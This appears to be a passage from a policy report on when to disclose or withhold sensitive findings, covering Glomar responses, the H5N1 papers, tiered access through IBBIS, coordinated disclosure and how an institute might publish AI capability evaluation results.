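A truthful "no" about the Buchanan might have avoided all this, but if the next ship had been armed, refusing to answer would have revealed that. In *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985*, Cronic used declassified documents to show that New Zealand had little strategic importance for the American military. Officials reacted sharply because they feared that more valuable allies, such as Australia, would copy the ban. Washington gave up a close relationship with a small ally to protect a rule that covered its whole fleet. No American warship visited New Zealand again until 2016, when Prime Minister John Key approved a visit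 by the USS Sampson.

The rule stayed in force after most of the weapons were removed. In 1992 the United States announced that its surface ships, attack submarines and naval aircraft no longer carried tactical nuclear weapons. Kristensen found that a Navy order of February 2006 still forbade sailors to reveal whether any specific ship carried them, although the same public document confirmed the general policy of not deploying them on these vessels and aircraft.

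The Navy kept the rule ready for use by refusing to say whether its ships carried nuclear weapons even when they carried none, absurd as that looks. Larsen and Wirtz (2025), in *Neither Confirm nor Deny*, point out that the United States is bringing back a nuclear cruise missile for submarines, which challenges its established public statements. If the Navy had spent 30 years telling ports "no", it would have to stop when the new missile went aboard, and the change would be obvious.

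General reassurances have the same weakness. Under an earlier version of the Defense Department's guidance, officials told the public that the United States did not generally deploy nuclear weapons with ground units or on surface ships. Under the 2023 version, they say only that they do not discuss what specific ships carry. The change may be only editorial, but a foreign analyst who compares the two versions can ask why the reassurance is gone, as readers of the Smyth Report could.

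The guidance does allow exceptions after an accident. The officer in charge must confirm that a nuclear weapon is present if the public may be in danger, and may confirm or deny it to prevent widespread alarm. Confirming a danger does the rule little harm, since people have to know about it anyway. Denying a weapon's presence to calm people is riskier, because it makes it harder for officers to say nothing after later accidents.

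### The CIA and the Glomar Explorer

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency normally has to say whether it has them and justify withholding any. If the existence of the records is secret, following this rule would reveal it.

In March 1975 several news organisations reported that the Hughes Glomar Explorer, supposedly a private research ship, belonged to the US government. The CIA had used it to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Other stories described the agency's efforts to keep the operation out of the news, and the journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi asked for its records of those efforts. Saying that the records existed but were secret would have confirmed the operation, so the CIA answered that government involvement could "neither be confirmed nor denied". Lawyers still call such a reply a Glomar response.

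In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., compared Phillippi's request to one for a document that said either "yes, we have records" or "no, we do not". Phillippi accepted that an agency might sometimes withhold such an answer, but objected that the trial judge had upheld the CIA's refusal to answer on the basis of sealed affidavits. The appeals court sent the case back and required the CIA to explain its position in public first, in as much detail as possible. This is easier for an agency with a general rule, because it can describe the harm from answering a whole class of questions without discussing the particular case.

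By then another part of the government had already weakened the CIA's position by disclosing in a Los Angeles tax case that the government owned the ship. According to the D.C. Circuit's later ruling in the same dispute, *Phillippi v. CIA*, the new Carter administration abandoned the refusal and acknowledged the CIA's role in May 1977.

News reports alone would not have forced it to do so. The Office of Government Information Services (2024), the federal office that oversees compliance with the act, explains that the original leak was not an official acknowledgement, but a reply confirming the records would have been.

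The courts later turned this distinction into a test. In *Fitzgibbon v. Central Intelligence Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 1990), a historian had requested files on Jesús de Galíndez, a critic of the Dominican dictatorship who vanished in New York in 1956. A congressional report had named a CIA station abroad, and the trial judge ordered the agency to release information about that station from an earlier period. The appeals court sided with the CIA, holding that a previous disclosure requires an agency to release information only if the disclosure was official and documented, matches the information requested, and is at least as specific.

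The D.C. Circuit also applied the test to a Glomar response, in *Wolf v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2007). A researcher wanted the CIA's records on Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician whose assassination in 1948 set off riots. The CIA argued that answering such requests would show foreign intelligence services whom it watched and help them direct their resources against it. The judges found this plausible even decades after Gaitán's death. But in 1948 the agency's director had read to Congress from dispatches that mentioned Gaitán, and the court held that he had officially acknowledged those records, which undermined the CIA's refusal nearly 60 years later.

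Whether an agency can keep refusing to confirm or deny something widely believed to be true depends on who has spoken about it publicly. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) contrasts two cases. EPIC, a privacy group, asked the National Security Agency about its reported partnership with Google and lost despite widespread news coverage, because the agency itself had confirmed nothing. The American Civil Liberties Union asked the CIA for records on drone strikes and won.

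Before the D.C. Circuit decided *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2013), President Obama had discussed drone strikes in a live internet forum, and his counterterrorism adviser had confirmed them in a speech. In 2009 Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, had told an audience that strikes in Pakistan were very precise and caused little collateral damage. The judges doubted that he could have known this without seeing any documents, and they refused to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible".

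Panetta apparently wanted to reassure his audience, and in doing so he helped end the CIA's refusal. The agency still did not have to hand over its files. The Department of Justice's *ACLU v. CIA* (2014) notes that the court left open a "no number no list" reply, in which an agency admits that it has records but won't say how many or describe them.

### The Energy Department's "no comment" rule

After a leak, people ask whether the leaked information is accurate. In *Nuclear Control Institute v. United States NRC* (1983), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained that confirming or denying a leaked document's authenticity can do harm beyond the leak itself, although the judge ordered the release of the memorandum in dispute. The government's affidavits in the *Progressive* case had done this kind of harm.

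The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014) bars staff with security clearances from making any "comment" on secret information they come across in the open press. Commenting means doing anything that would help an uncleared person find the information, or would confirm that it is secret or technically accurate.

This covers much more than speech. An employee may collect articles about uranium centrifuges, but not keep a collection of only those that contain secrets, because it would show readers where to look, as would the withheld bibliography of the Nth Country Experiment. Under the Department of Energy's training slides (2014), an employee may send a colleague a link marked "FYI" but not one marked "Check out paragraph 3". Ridicule is also forbidden, because an employee who says he hopes terrorists read an article, since its design is a joke, has told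 them not to use that design.

In one example from the slides, an official makes the same mistake that the institute's press officer made earlier. Asked whether there are nuclear weapons in countries x, y and z, the official answers "No", "No" and "No comment". The recommended reply to the first question is that there are or have been weapons in a number of countries, and that the official can't discuss locations further. If a neighbour asks, the advice is to be vague, make a joke or change the subject.

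In one of the department's own model answers, the official says that the department "doesn't confirm or deny the presence of weapons in most countries". An attentive listener would ask which countries are the exceptions, and could learn something from the refusal to name them.

The department can discuss leaked secrets when safety, public health or the environment requires it. If a leak is authoritative or credible enough, the department must consider declassifying the information. This lets it stop protecting information that few people still consider secret. The CIA either had no such procedure or did not use it in the drone case. Employees who deliberately confirm a secret face penalties that can include prosecution.

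### Five rules for 20 evaluations

Suppose the institute tests 20 models and four give alarming results. Outsiders know that it tested all 20 and that about a fifth of results are alarming, but not which ones. Each rule gives them a different amount of information.

| Rule | Chance that a missing report was alarming | What the public learns | What an adversary learns | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
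| Publish all | No reports are missing | All 20 results | Which four models to try | Secrecy about the four |
| Publish none | 20% | Nothing about any one model | Nothing about any one model | Warnings, reassurance and outside checks |
| Publish only reassuring results | 100% | Which 16 passed and, by elimination, which four did not | The same four names, without details | Secrecy about the main finding, and trust in the institute's reports |
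| Withhold half the reassuring results as cover | 33% | Eight models passed | A list of 12 models, of which four are worth trying | Eight reassuring reports |
| Publish all after a fixed delay | 20% until the delay ends | All 20 results, but late | Nothing at first, then the four names | Early warnings |

A rule of publishing only the reassuring results gives an adversary the same four model names as full publication would, without telling the public what is wrong with those models. The rule may appeal to a cautious official, and it does protect details such as which task a model helped with.

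None of these rules can reduce suspicion overall, because four of the 20 results are alarming whatever the institute publishes. If it clears eight models, the chance that any one of the other 12 is alarming rises to about 0.33, and 12 × 0.33 is still about four. Clearing some models therefore increases suspicion of developers whose harmless models are left uncleared to conceal the alarming ones.

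Cover also becomes expensive quickly. If a is the number of alarming results, and s is the highest chance of danger that the institute wants outsiders to infer from a missing report, it must withhold this many reassuring reports:

w = a × (1 − s) / s

If four of an institute's 20 evaluations produce alarming results, it has to withhold four other reports as well to reduce the chance that any given withheld report is alarming to 50 per cent. Reducing it to 33 per cent means withholding eight others, and reducing it to 25 per cent means withholding 12, which leaves only four reports to publish.

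Before it first tests a model, the institute should decide by lot whether to withhold the result as cover if the model proves harmless, and it should keep that decision for any later tests. If officials choose after the test, they will probably release the results that people most want to see, and a missing report on a popular model will look worse than one on an obscure model. Suppose the institute instead draws a new lot for each of three tests of the same model, and the tests would all give the same result. The chance that a model with no report is dangerous rises from 33 per cent after one test to 67 per cent after three, because a harmless model would probably have had a report by then.

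Developers can also defeat the scheme. If the eight developers whose good results the institute withheld publish convincing tests of their own, only four models remain without a report, and outsiders know their results were bad. To prevent this, the institute would need all the developers to agree before testing began not to publish their own tests, and they would have little reason to do so.

A fixed delay avoids most of these problems, as long as it is the same for every model. If the institute normally publishes after 90 days but waits longer when a developer has not fixed a dangerous model, readers can infer from a missing report on day 91 that the model is dangerous. But the developer in the original example planned to start selling its model in three weeks, so with a 90-day delay people could be using a dangerous model for more than two months without a warning.

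The institute could apply different rules to different layers of its study, publishing the overall finding for all 20 models and withholding the task and the transcripts for all 20. Nobody could then infer anything about a particular model from the missing details, and the public would still get the warnings. An adversary would learn which four models were dangerous, but could discover much of that anyway once they were on sale. This seems a better rule than total silence for a model that will soon be public, but it would be a poor choice for a flaw that outsiders couldn't find quickly.

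### Nuclear tests and precautionary safeguards in AI

AI developers already withhold one class of results in this way. Anthropic tests its Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic says that it does not publish the results of these tests. Since the policy covers both good and bad results, readers can infer nothing from the missing nuclear scores. The same card includes biology results, so if a later card left those out, readers would have good reason to worry.

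Developers can follow the same disclosure rule for good and bad results unusually easily when they test a model's nuclear knowledge. Some of the test material may be Restricted Data, so the law can require secrecy whatever the result. Developers also have little commercial reason to boast about the results, because few customers choose a model for its nuclear knowledge. Consistency is harder in biology and cyberattack, where developers have published results for years and one that suddenly stopped would look as if it had something to hide.

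The drawback is that outsiders can't tell whether the nuclear tests are any good. They could also guess a test's result if Anthropic delayed one model right after its nuclear test and released the next on time.

A company's actions reveal less if it adds safeguards before it knows it needs them. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for that rating. In February 2026 it took the same precaution over cyberattacks with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Anthropic had similarly released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

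Suppose four of a developer's 20 models have passed a threshold for dangerous capabilities, six are just below it, and ten are clearly below. The developer's tests can't reliably distinguish the six from the four. If the developer waits for proof and adds safeguards only to the four, outsiders can tell from the safeguards which models passed. If it adds safeguards to all ten models that might have passed, a model with safeguards has a 40 per cent chance of being over the threshold.

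Outsiders still learn that the other ten models are clearly below the threshold, so precaution conceals less than a Glomar response. OpenAI does not seem to have meant it as concealment, since it openly described its uncertainty and published test scores in its system cards that readers could use to make their own estimates. The main advantage of precaution is that the developer can protect people without first having to prove or announce that the model is dangerous.

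If a developer says it added safeguards "as a precaution" when it is unsure whether a model is dangerous, but drops the phrase once it has proof, readers will notice which models are confirmed. Keeping the phrase for a model it knows to be dangerous would mislead them. It would be more honest to say that the developer adds these safeguards to every model it can't clear, including those that have crossed the danger threshold, and does not disclose which are which. Few developers could keep to that while also publishing detailed scores.

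### Costs, and what makes a rule hold

People lose trust in an organisation that refuses to confirm what they already know. A watchdog group asked the CIA to review Iraq's 2002 weapons declaration for release, and the CIA would neither confirm nor deny having it. The Federation of American Scientists, which had obtained the table of contents, accused the agency of making "a mockery of its legal obligations". The Navy also refuses to answer when the answer about a ship seems obvious, but it has other ships to protect, and for many of them the answer could once have been yes or no. Nobody could seriously believe that the CIA lacked the Iraqi declaration. A disclosure rule should therefore cover questions that outsiders can't already answer with confidence.

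Uneven use of Glomar responses does further damage. Sparks, in *Census Bureau can “neither confirm nor deny” that it shared info*, describes asking the bureau in 2015 whether certain agencies, including the Drug Enforcement Administration, had used its records. A week earlier, another man had sent a similar request that did not name that agency. The bureau told him that no such records existed, but gave Sparks a Glomar response. Sparks recognised that this could mean anything from a secret arrangement with the drug agency to poor record-keeping, but the difference made him suspicious. The bureau may have raised that suspicion only because two officials handled such requests differently.

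Uniform silence can also hide mistakes. Phillippi wanted to know how the CIA had dealt with the press, a fair subject for public scrutiny, but the reply that protected the submarine operation also hid the agency's conduct. If three of the institute's 20 trials had used a bad comparison group and it published nothing, outsiders could not notice. The 2026 freedom-of-information suit over AI testing may show how far courts will let the government keep evaluations secret in this way. The institute can reduce the problem by publishing its methods and the number of trials that failed, without linking the failures to particular models.

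Disclosure rules are hardest to keep when the result is good. Suppose the institute publishes nothing, and a minister facing hostile questions truthfully says that the latest model passed its test. If people now expect ministers to do this for half of all reassuring results, each later silence should raise their estimate of the chance of an alarming result from 20 to 33 per cent. If they expect it for every reassuring result, silence means that the result was alarming. Officials will be most tempted to speak when a false rumour is hurting a company whose model did well, and the rule requires them to leave it uncorrected.

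The rule has to bind everyone who might speak. The tax case in Los Angeles and Panetta's speech both undermined the CIA, although neither was a response to a request for its records. The institute would need written agreement from ministers, the developer, its contractors and its volunteers, and a standard reply for all of them to use. Its staff would also need practice with easy questions, where the honest answer is "no" and refusing to give it seems silly.

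Exceptions work best when something outside the organisation's control triggers them and the organisation must then act. "We will warn the public if people are in immediate danger" is safe because silence then shows only that the institute knows of no immediate danger. "We may comment to correct a misleading story" would allow the institute to repeat the minister's mistake.

The institute should also decide in advance how the rule can end or change. If it abandons the rule for one model because the result has already become public, it will be pressed to do the same for the next. It could instead promise to release every result once the model has been on sale for a year. If it later finds that it has withheld too much, it can change the rule for all evaluations that begin after a stated date, before anyone knows their results.

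## Redaction, restricted access and delay

A disclosure rule determines which results an organisation will publish, but a single result can contain both safe and unsafe parts. The organisation can redact the unsafe parts and publish the rest. It can also restrict access to the unsafe parts, sharing them only with vetted people under stated conditions. Or it can delay wider publication until it has told the people who could repair a weakness, or hold everything back until a set date.

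| Form of release | Who gets what | Who vets the readers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Everyone gets the finding, and nobody outside gets the sensitive details | Nobody, though an editor or adviser chooses the cuts | Colleagues have already seen the full version, or defenders need the missing parts |
| Restricted access | Everyone gets the finding, and approved applicants get the details | A government office, a journal or an independent body | Nobody agrees to run it, or an approved reader leaks the details |
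| Defenders first | People who can repair the weakness get the details early, and everyone else gets a report later | The finder, or a coordinator | No repair exists, or the news gets out before the repair is ready |
| Delay | Nobody outside gets anything until a set date, then everyone gets everything | Nobody | Somebody else publishes first, or the time passes without anyone using it |

After its novice trial, the institute could combine these methods by publishing the finding, telling the developer and the DNA suppliers which steps the model helped with, and letting approved researchers read the transcripts. But somebody has to decide what to redact, check the applicants and make the repairs. The best-known attempt at redaction in biology failed largely because nobody would do one of those jobs.

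### The H5N1 papers

By the spring of 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) knew of 602 people who had caught the bird flu virus H5N1, and roughly 60 per cent of them had died, as Tu reports in *Between Publishing and Perishing?*. The virus did not spread easily between people, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. To find out, Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, separately altered the virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. In 2011 Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

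Fouchier also announced his result at an influenza conference, so the main finding was public regardless of what the journals decided to do about the details. Newspapers quoted his description of the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for its opinion. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals leave out the information needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* records that the vote was unanimous. The board hoped to warn health officials that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus without showing anybody how to make one. It could only advise, because it had no legal authority over the articles (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States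 Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The National Academies report that *Science* printed the 1918 influenza paper in 2005 without the changes the board had suggested.

This time the researchers accepted the advice at first. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues also agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

The board's chair said that people with a legitimate need to know should still get the withheld details, so somebody had to decide who those people were, send them the full papers and stop them from passing the papers on. The editors of *Science* and *Nature* did not know how to do that. Many of the people who needed the details worked abroad, in countries where the virus was circulating, so an American office would have had to judge the credentials of foreign scientists. Ken Berns, a member of the board, says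 in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for forwarding the details, and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

Tu also raises a legal difficulty. The board had recommended a middle course between classification and open publication, but Reagan's directive on fundamental research does not provide for one. The directive probably did not prevent the journals from making cuts voluntarily, but the government had no existing rules for handling such a paper.

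Even a working system might not have kept the details secret for long. Tu expected hundreds of scientists to qualify for access. To illustrate with invented figures, if each approved reader had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent with 20 readers and about 78 per cent with 300.

Vetting is also weak against an expert with bad intentions. The FBI identified Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax in government laboratories for decades, as the person behind the anthrax letters of 2001. Tu asks whether a need-to-know system would have stopped him. It probably would not have, because he needed the information for his job.

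### The votes of March 2012

In February 2012 the WHO brought together 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries, who called for full publication. The authors presented unpublished data at the meeting and then revised their papers, and the US government asked its board to review them again.

The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March, questioned the authors and heard a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. On Fouchier's paper they voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions, but only after further scientific clarification. They also asked him not to add anything that would help someone build a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals.

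The majority thought that neither revised paper described such a virus, and that nobody could therefore use the papers to cause harm in the near term. They had heard new evidence that knowing the specific mutations might help laboratories monitor the virus in birds and other animals, and help governments choose vaccine strains. They also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect people, and would cooperate less in preparing for a pandemic.

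The six members in the minority thought that Fouchier's virus spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the strain he had started with, so his paper would immediately help an attacker. They worried less about Kawaoka's paper, because he had used less virulent strains. They also doubted the benefits of publishing. They argued that viruses in nature might not evolve in the same way as the laboratory viruses, so searching for the published mutations could distract people from more important ones, and that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

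The two sides disagreed most about how dangerous the altered virus was, even though they had read the same manuscripts and heard the same briefings. More experiments might have settled the question, but the researchers had agreed not to do any. The majority concentrated on near-term misuse, although the risk from a published method can grow with time, as with the 1918 virus.

The 12 members who voted for publication may still have considered the details dangerous. By March they knew that redaction would leave health officials without the information, since nobody had built a way to share it. One member also alleged that the National Institutes of Health, which managed the board, had chosen speakers who favoured publication. The board still reported a "critical need" for a mechanism to share sensitive findings, and all 18 voting members agreed.

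The Dutch government then told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish, because Dutch export law covers knowledge as well as goods. He faced up to six years in prison if he published without one. He said he would ignore the requirement, but later applied for the licence and received it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, who wanted all such research to stop, called controls at the publication stage "utterly futile". Scientists outside the two laboratories already knew much of what the board proposed to cut. Ebright's judgment is probably too sweeping, since the cuts could still have kept the methods from people outside that group. But the board recommended the cuts before anyone had arranged for health officials to receive the full papers, and after that it had little to offer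 the countries that wanted the information.

### Two papers on botulinum toxin

In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted a paper that mathematically modeled a botulinum toxin attack on the milk supply. The journal had already sent reporters an embargoed proof when a senior federal health official wrote to object. The journal postponed publication while its representatives met with officials, and the paper came out about a month late. The delay gave the government time to make its case but did little to protect milk drinkers, because dairies could hardly change how they process milk in a month and reporters already had the text.

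In October 2013, the Californian researchers Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon reported a new botulinum toxin in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*. It was one of the toxins made by bacteria from a baby with botulism, and none of the antitoxins that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) supplied could neutralise it in the standard test on mice. After consulting federal agencies, the researchers withheld the toxin's gene sequence, which could have helped somebody make the toxin without having the bacteria. They intended to release the sequence once an effective antitoxin was available.

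Other scientists published a draft of the bacterium's genome in late 2014. In 2015 CDC scientists reported that the toxin combined features of known types, and that existing type A antitoxin neutralised it completely. Doctors already used products containing this antitoxin to treat botulism.

Given what Barash and Arnon knew in 2013, withholding the sequence was sensible. But for about a year, most other laboratories could not compare the toxin with known ones to see which antitoxins to test more thoroughly. They also could not independently check the claim that the toxin was an entirely new type, and health officials had to take seriously a poison with no known treatment. Requiring an antitoxin before releasing the sequence made this worse, because the people best placed to find one would have wanted the sequence. Promptly sharing it with a few laboratories that test antitoxins might have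 ended the alarm much sooner, with little extra risk.

### Microsoft's tiered release

In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could produce dangerous sequences that some screening software missed. Companies that make DNA to order use this software to check customers' orders. When the researchers published, they had an organisation ready to handle requests for access to restricted material.

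The researchers privately told the companies and the software's makers about the problem, and worked with them on repairs before publishing. The paper described the problem and the response in general terms. The researchers gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva.

IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how hazardous it is. Applicants have to say who they are, where they work and what they want to do, and experts review their requests. Successful applicants sign an agreement that restricts how they use the material and whom they show it to. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this. The arrangement also provides for lifting restrictions that are no longer necessary, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

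The H5N1 board had almost none of this. In 2012 nobody had the money, authority or will to check applicants, whereas IBBIS agreed to do so before the paper appeared. *Science* also accepted that readers would have to apply for part of the evidence. Still, an applicant with good credentials and bad intentions could get through, as Ivins might have. A scientist at a small or little-known institution may also find it harder to prove a legitimate need than one at a famous university. It is too early to know how common either problem will be.

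Deciding what to restrict was difficult too. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that worked on the project, described the review of an earlier report on it. He said reviewers' opinions varied widely with their tolerance for risk, and the most cautious had the most influence because information was removed until everyone was satisfied.

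If every reviewer has a veto, adding reviewers makes a report shorter even when none of them is especially cautious. Suppose each of eight reviewers has an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting to any harmless detail. Together they would remove about 57 per cent of the harmless details. If removing a detail took five objections, they would remove almost none. Diggans wanted agreed categories of information hazard so that reviewers would have to defend their objections in the same terms.

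Nick Sofroniew of the AI company EvolutionaryScale told the workshop that the company had redacted the training data for its protein-design model, ESM3, by leaving out millions of viral sequences. The model remained useful for most purposes but became worse at some tasks involving viruses, and Sofroniew acknowledged that this made it less valuable to vaccine developers. The experts the company consulted about the risks agreed fairly easily, perhaps because it had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. A company that can vet its users could offer them a fuller version of such a model.

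But vetting users costs money. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, told the workshop that academic researchers and small start-ups can't afford to run vetting systems, and that governments would have to help pay for them.

From 13 October 2026, American rules will require companies to check DNA orders for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, not only for those that resemble entries on a government list. Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had promised guidance on meeting the new standard but had not issued it by 2 October.

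### Telling defenders first

Microsoft's researchers borrowed their approach from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, the maker could keep the flaw secret indefinitely and would have little reason to fix it quickly.

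O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a similar system for dangerous abilities in AI models, after interviewing 66 experts. Developers, outside testers, independent researchers or government institutes ("finders") would report evidence of such an ability to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to "defenders", such as government agencies, AI companies and DNA suppliers. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public, and therefore attackers, hear about the ability.

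In one invented example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs critical infrastructure. The developer tells a coordinator, which alerts the federal cybersecurity agency. The agency confirms the result, the developer tightens its security, and together they use the model to find flaws and get them repaired. When a hostile country builds an equally capable model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

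The example works because the ability that makes the model dangerous also helps the defenders, and because they get a year to prepare. Defenders often have neither advantage when the weakness is biological. If a virus can evade a vaccine, the weakness is in people's immune systems, which can't be updated like software. Someone has to develop a new vaccine, test it for safety, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. The DNA-screening problem was an exception because the danger was biological but the weakness was in software.

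The time a repair takes also determines whether secrecy can last long enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that each week there is a 2 per cent chance that a secret leaks or that somebody else discovers it. If the repair takes six weeks, the chance that the secret gets out first is about 11 per cent:

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.11

If the repair is a vaccine that takes three years, the chance is about 96 per cent. A fixed 90-day delay would therefore suit many software flaws but do little about a weakness in a vaccine. For such a weakness, the choice is closer to publishing or trying to restrict the details indefinitely.

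The institute's trial falls between these cases. The developer can quickly train a hosted model to refuse certain questions, and DNA suppliers can watch for certain orders. Three weeks' warning before the launch would help both, especially if people will be able to download the model.

The United States has adopted parts of the 2024 proposal, but Congress does not appear to have created the clearinghouse. The proposal built on an executive order by President Biden that required developers to report certain test results, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. CAISI still tests models, and the voluntary testing framework of August 2026 lets the government learn early what models can do. The framework's rules are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether that knowledge reaches hospitals or DNA suppliers.

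Companies have also begun to warn each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A California law passed that September requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office and to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. An alarming test result is not necessarily an incident under that law, so someone outside the company who finds one may still have no obvious place to report it.

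### Guidelines for deciding before publication

The H5N1 board saw the papers only after the experiments were over. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, set out a way to start earlier. They wrote the guidelines, which have not been through peer review, for a biosecurity centre at the research organisation RAND. The process has four steps:

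1. Before submitting a proposal, the lead researcher fills in a short form, which usually takes less than half an hour. If the project could produce an information hazard, the researcher describes who might misuse it, how severe the harm could be, what benefits the work offers and how to reduce the risk. Managers then decide whether the project can go ahead.
2. Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the midpoint, the researcher answers 16 more detailed questions.
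3. The answers produce two scores from 1 to 5, one for the likelihood of harm and one for its consequences. Managers find the matching square on a five-by-five grid, which puts the project into one of four risk groups.
4. At the end, before publication, the researcher completes both forms again, and managers look for hazards that nobody had expected.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
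| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Publish the results without hazardous details, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences falls into the intermediate group. If managers need more expertise, they can bring in an independent review group.

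The final step is important because researchers can't always predict what they will find. The Australian mousepox team would probably have answered "no" on the first form, since it was trying to sterilise mice.

The grid is less reliable for rare disasters because it gives the same likelihood score to a chance of 0.01 per cent and a chance of 1 per cent. For a hypothetical attack that would kill a million people, the expected deaths are 100 at the lower chance and 10,000 at the higher. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend calculating the expected harm of such events directly. The scores also leave out the benefits of publishing, which managers have to weigh separately, so they could be justified in publishing one paper in full and cutting another with the same score.

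Sharing results only with selected people may be harder than the table suggests. One expert the RAND team consulted warned that information is very difficult to control once the government has it, even on a need-to-know basis. The institute would do better to decide who may receive its transcripts, and on what terms, before it recruits volunteers.

### American policy since the 2024 rules

After the H5N1 dispute, the American government shifted its focus from finished papers to research proposals. Rules issued in March 2012 required federal agencies to review proposed work on 15 dangerous agents and toxins if it might have any of seven effects, such as making a disease spread more easily. Epstein points out that these reviews would have caught the H5N1 experiments before they began. The government added more rules over the next decade and in May 2024 combined them in a single policy on dual-use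 research and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

Epstein criticises the 2024 policy for dropping a 2013 principle that researchers should not create a pandemic virus unless something like it could arise naturally. Without that principle, scientists could justify making a virus to study a danger that exists only because they made it.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. NIH issued notices that May and June to carry out the order, including one on terminating or suspending existing projects. The replacement came more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026.

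As of early October 2026, the new policy has replaced the old one on paper, but agencies are still working out how to apply it. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November as the policy's effective date.

The new policy no longer depends on a list of pathogens, so it can cover research on any biological agent. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must check all their life-science projects, including those nobody considered risky, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. The broader scope should catch dangers that a list would miss, but it also gives reviewers much more to read and leaves them less certain which projects the policy covers.

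Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for a group that campaigns against risky research, welcomes the change. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he interprets the policy as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, as well as the reconstruction of the 1918 virus. Other infectious disease experts fear that it will stop carefully regulated work that helps countries prepare for outbreaks. Much the same disagreement divided the board in 2012, but the decision now comes before anyone knows what the experiment would reveal.

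The government has been more cautious about restricting AI in biology. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor such research, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), but the government will not impose a general ban on funding it.

Stopping an experiment is more effective than removing details from a paper, because there are then no details to leak. But the funding ban does not directly apply to a foreign or privately funded laboratory that takes no American federal money. If such a laboratory sent *Science* a paper like Fouchier's, the editors would again have to decide what to print. They could now ask an organisation like IBBIS to hold the details, but official advice might be harder to get. Atanda and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found the NSABB has not offered that kind of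 help since the H5N1 controversy.

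## What to report from an AI capability evaluation

Once an institute has set its disclosure rule, it has to decide what to put in the report. An evaluation of an AI model has about a dozen items that the institute can publish or withhold separately. Developers, researchers and governments have each given advice on which ones to publish.

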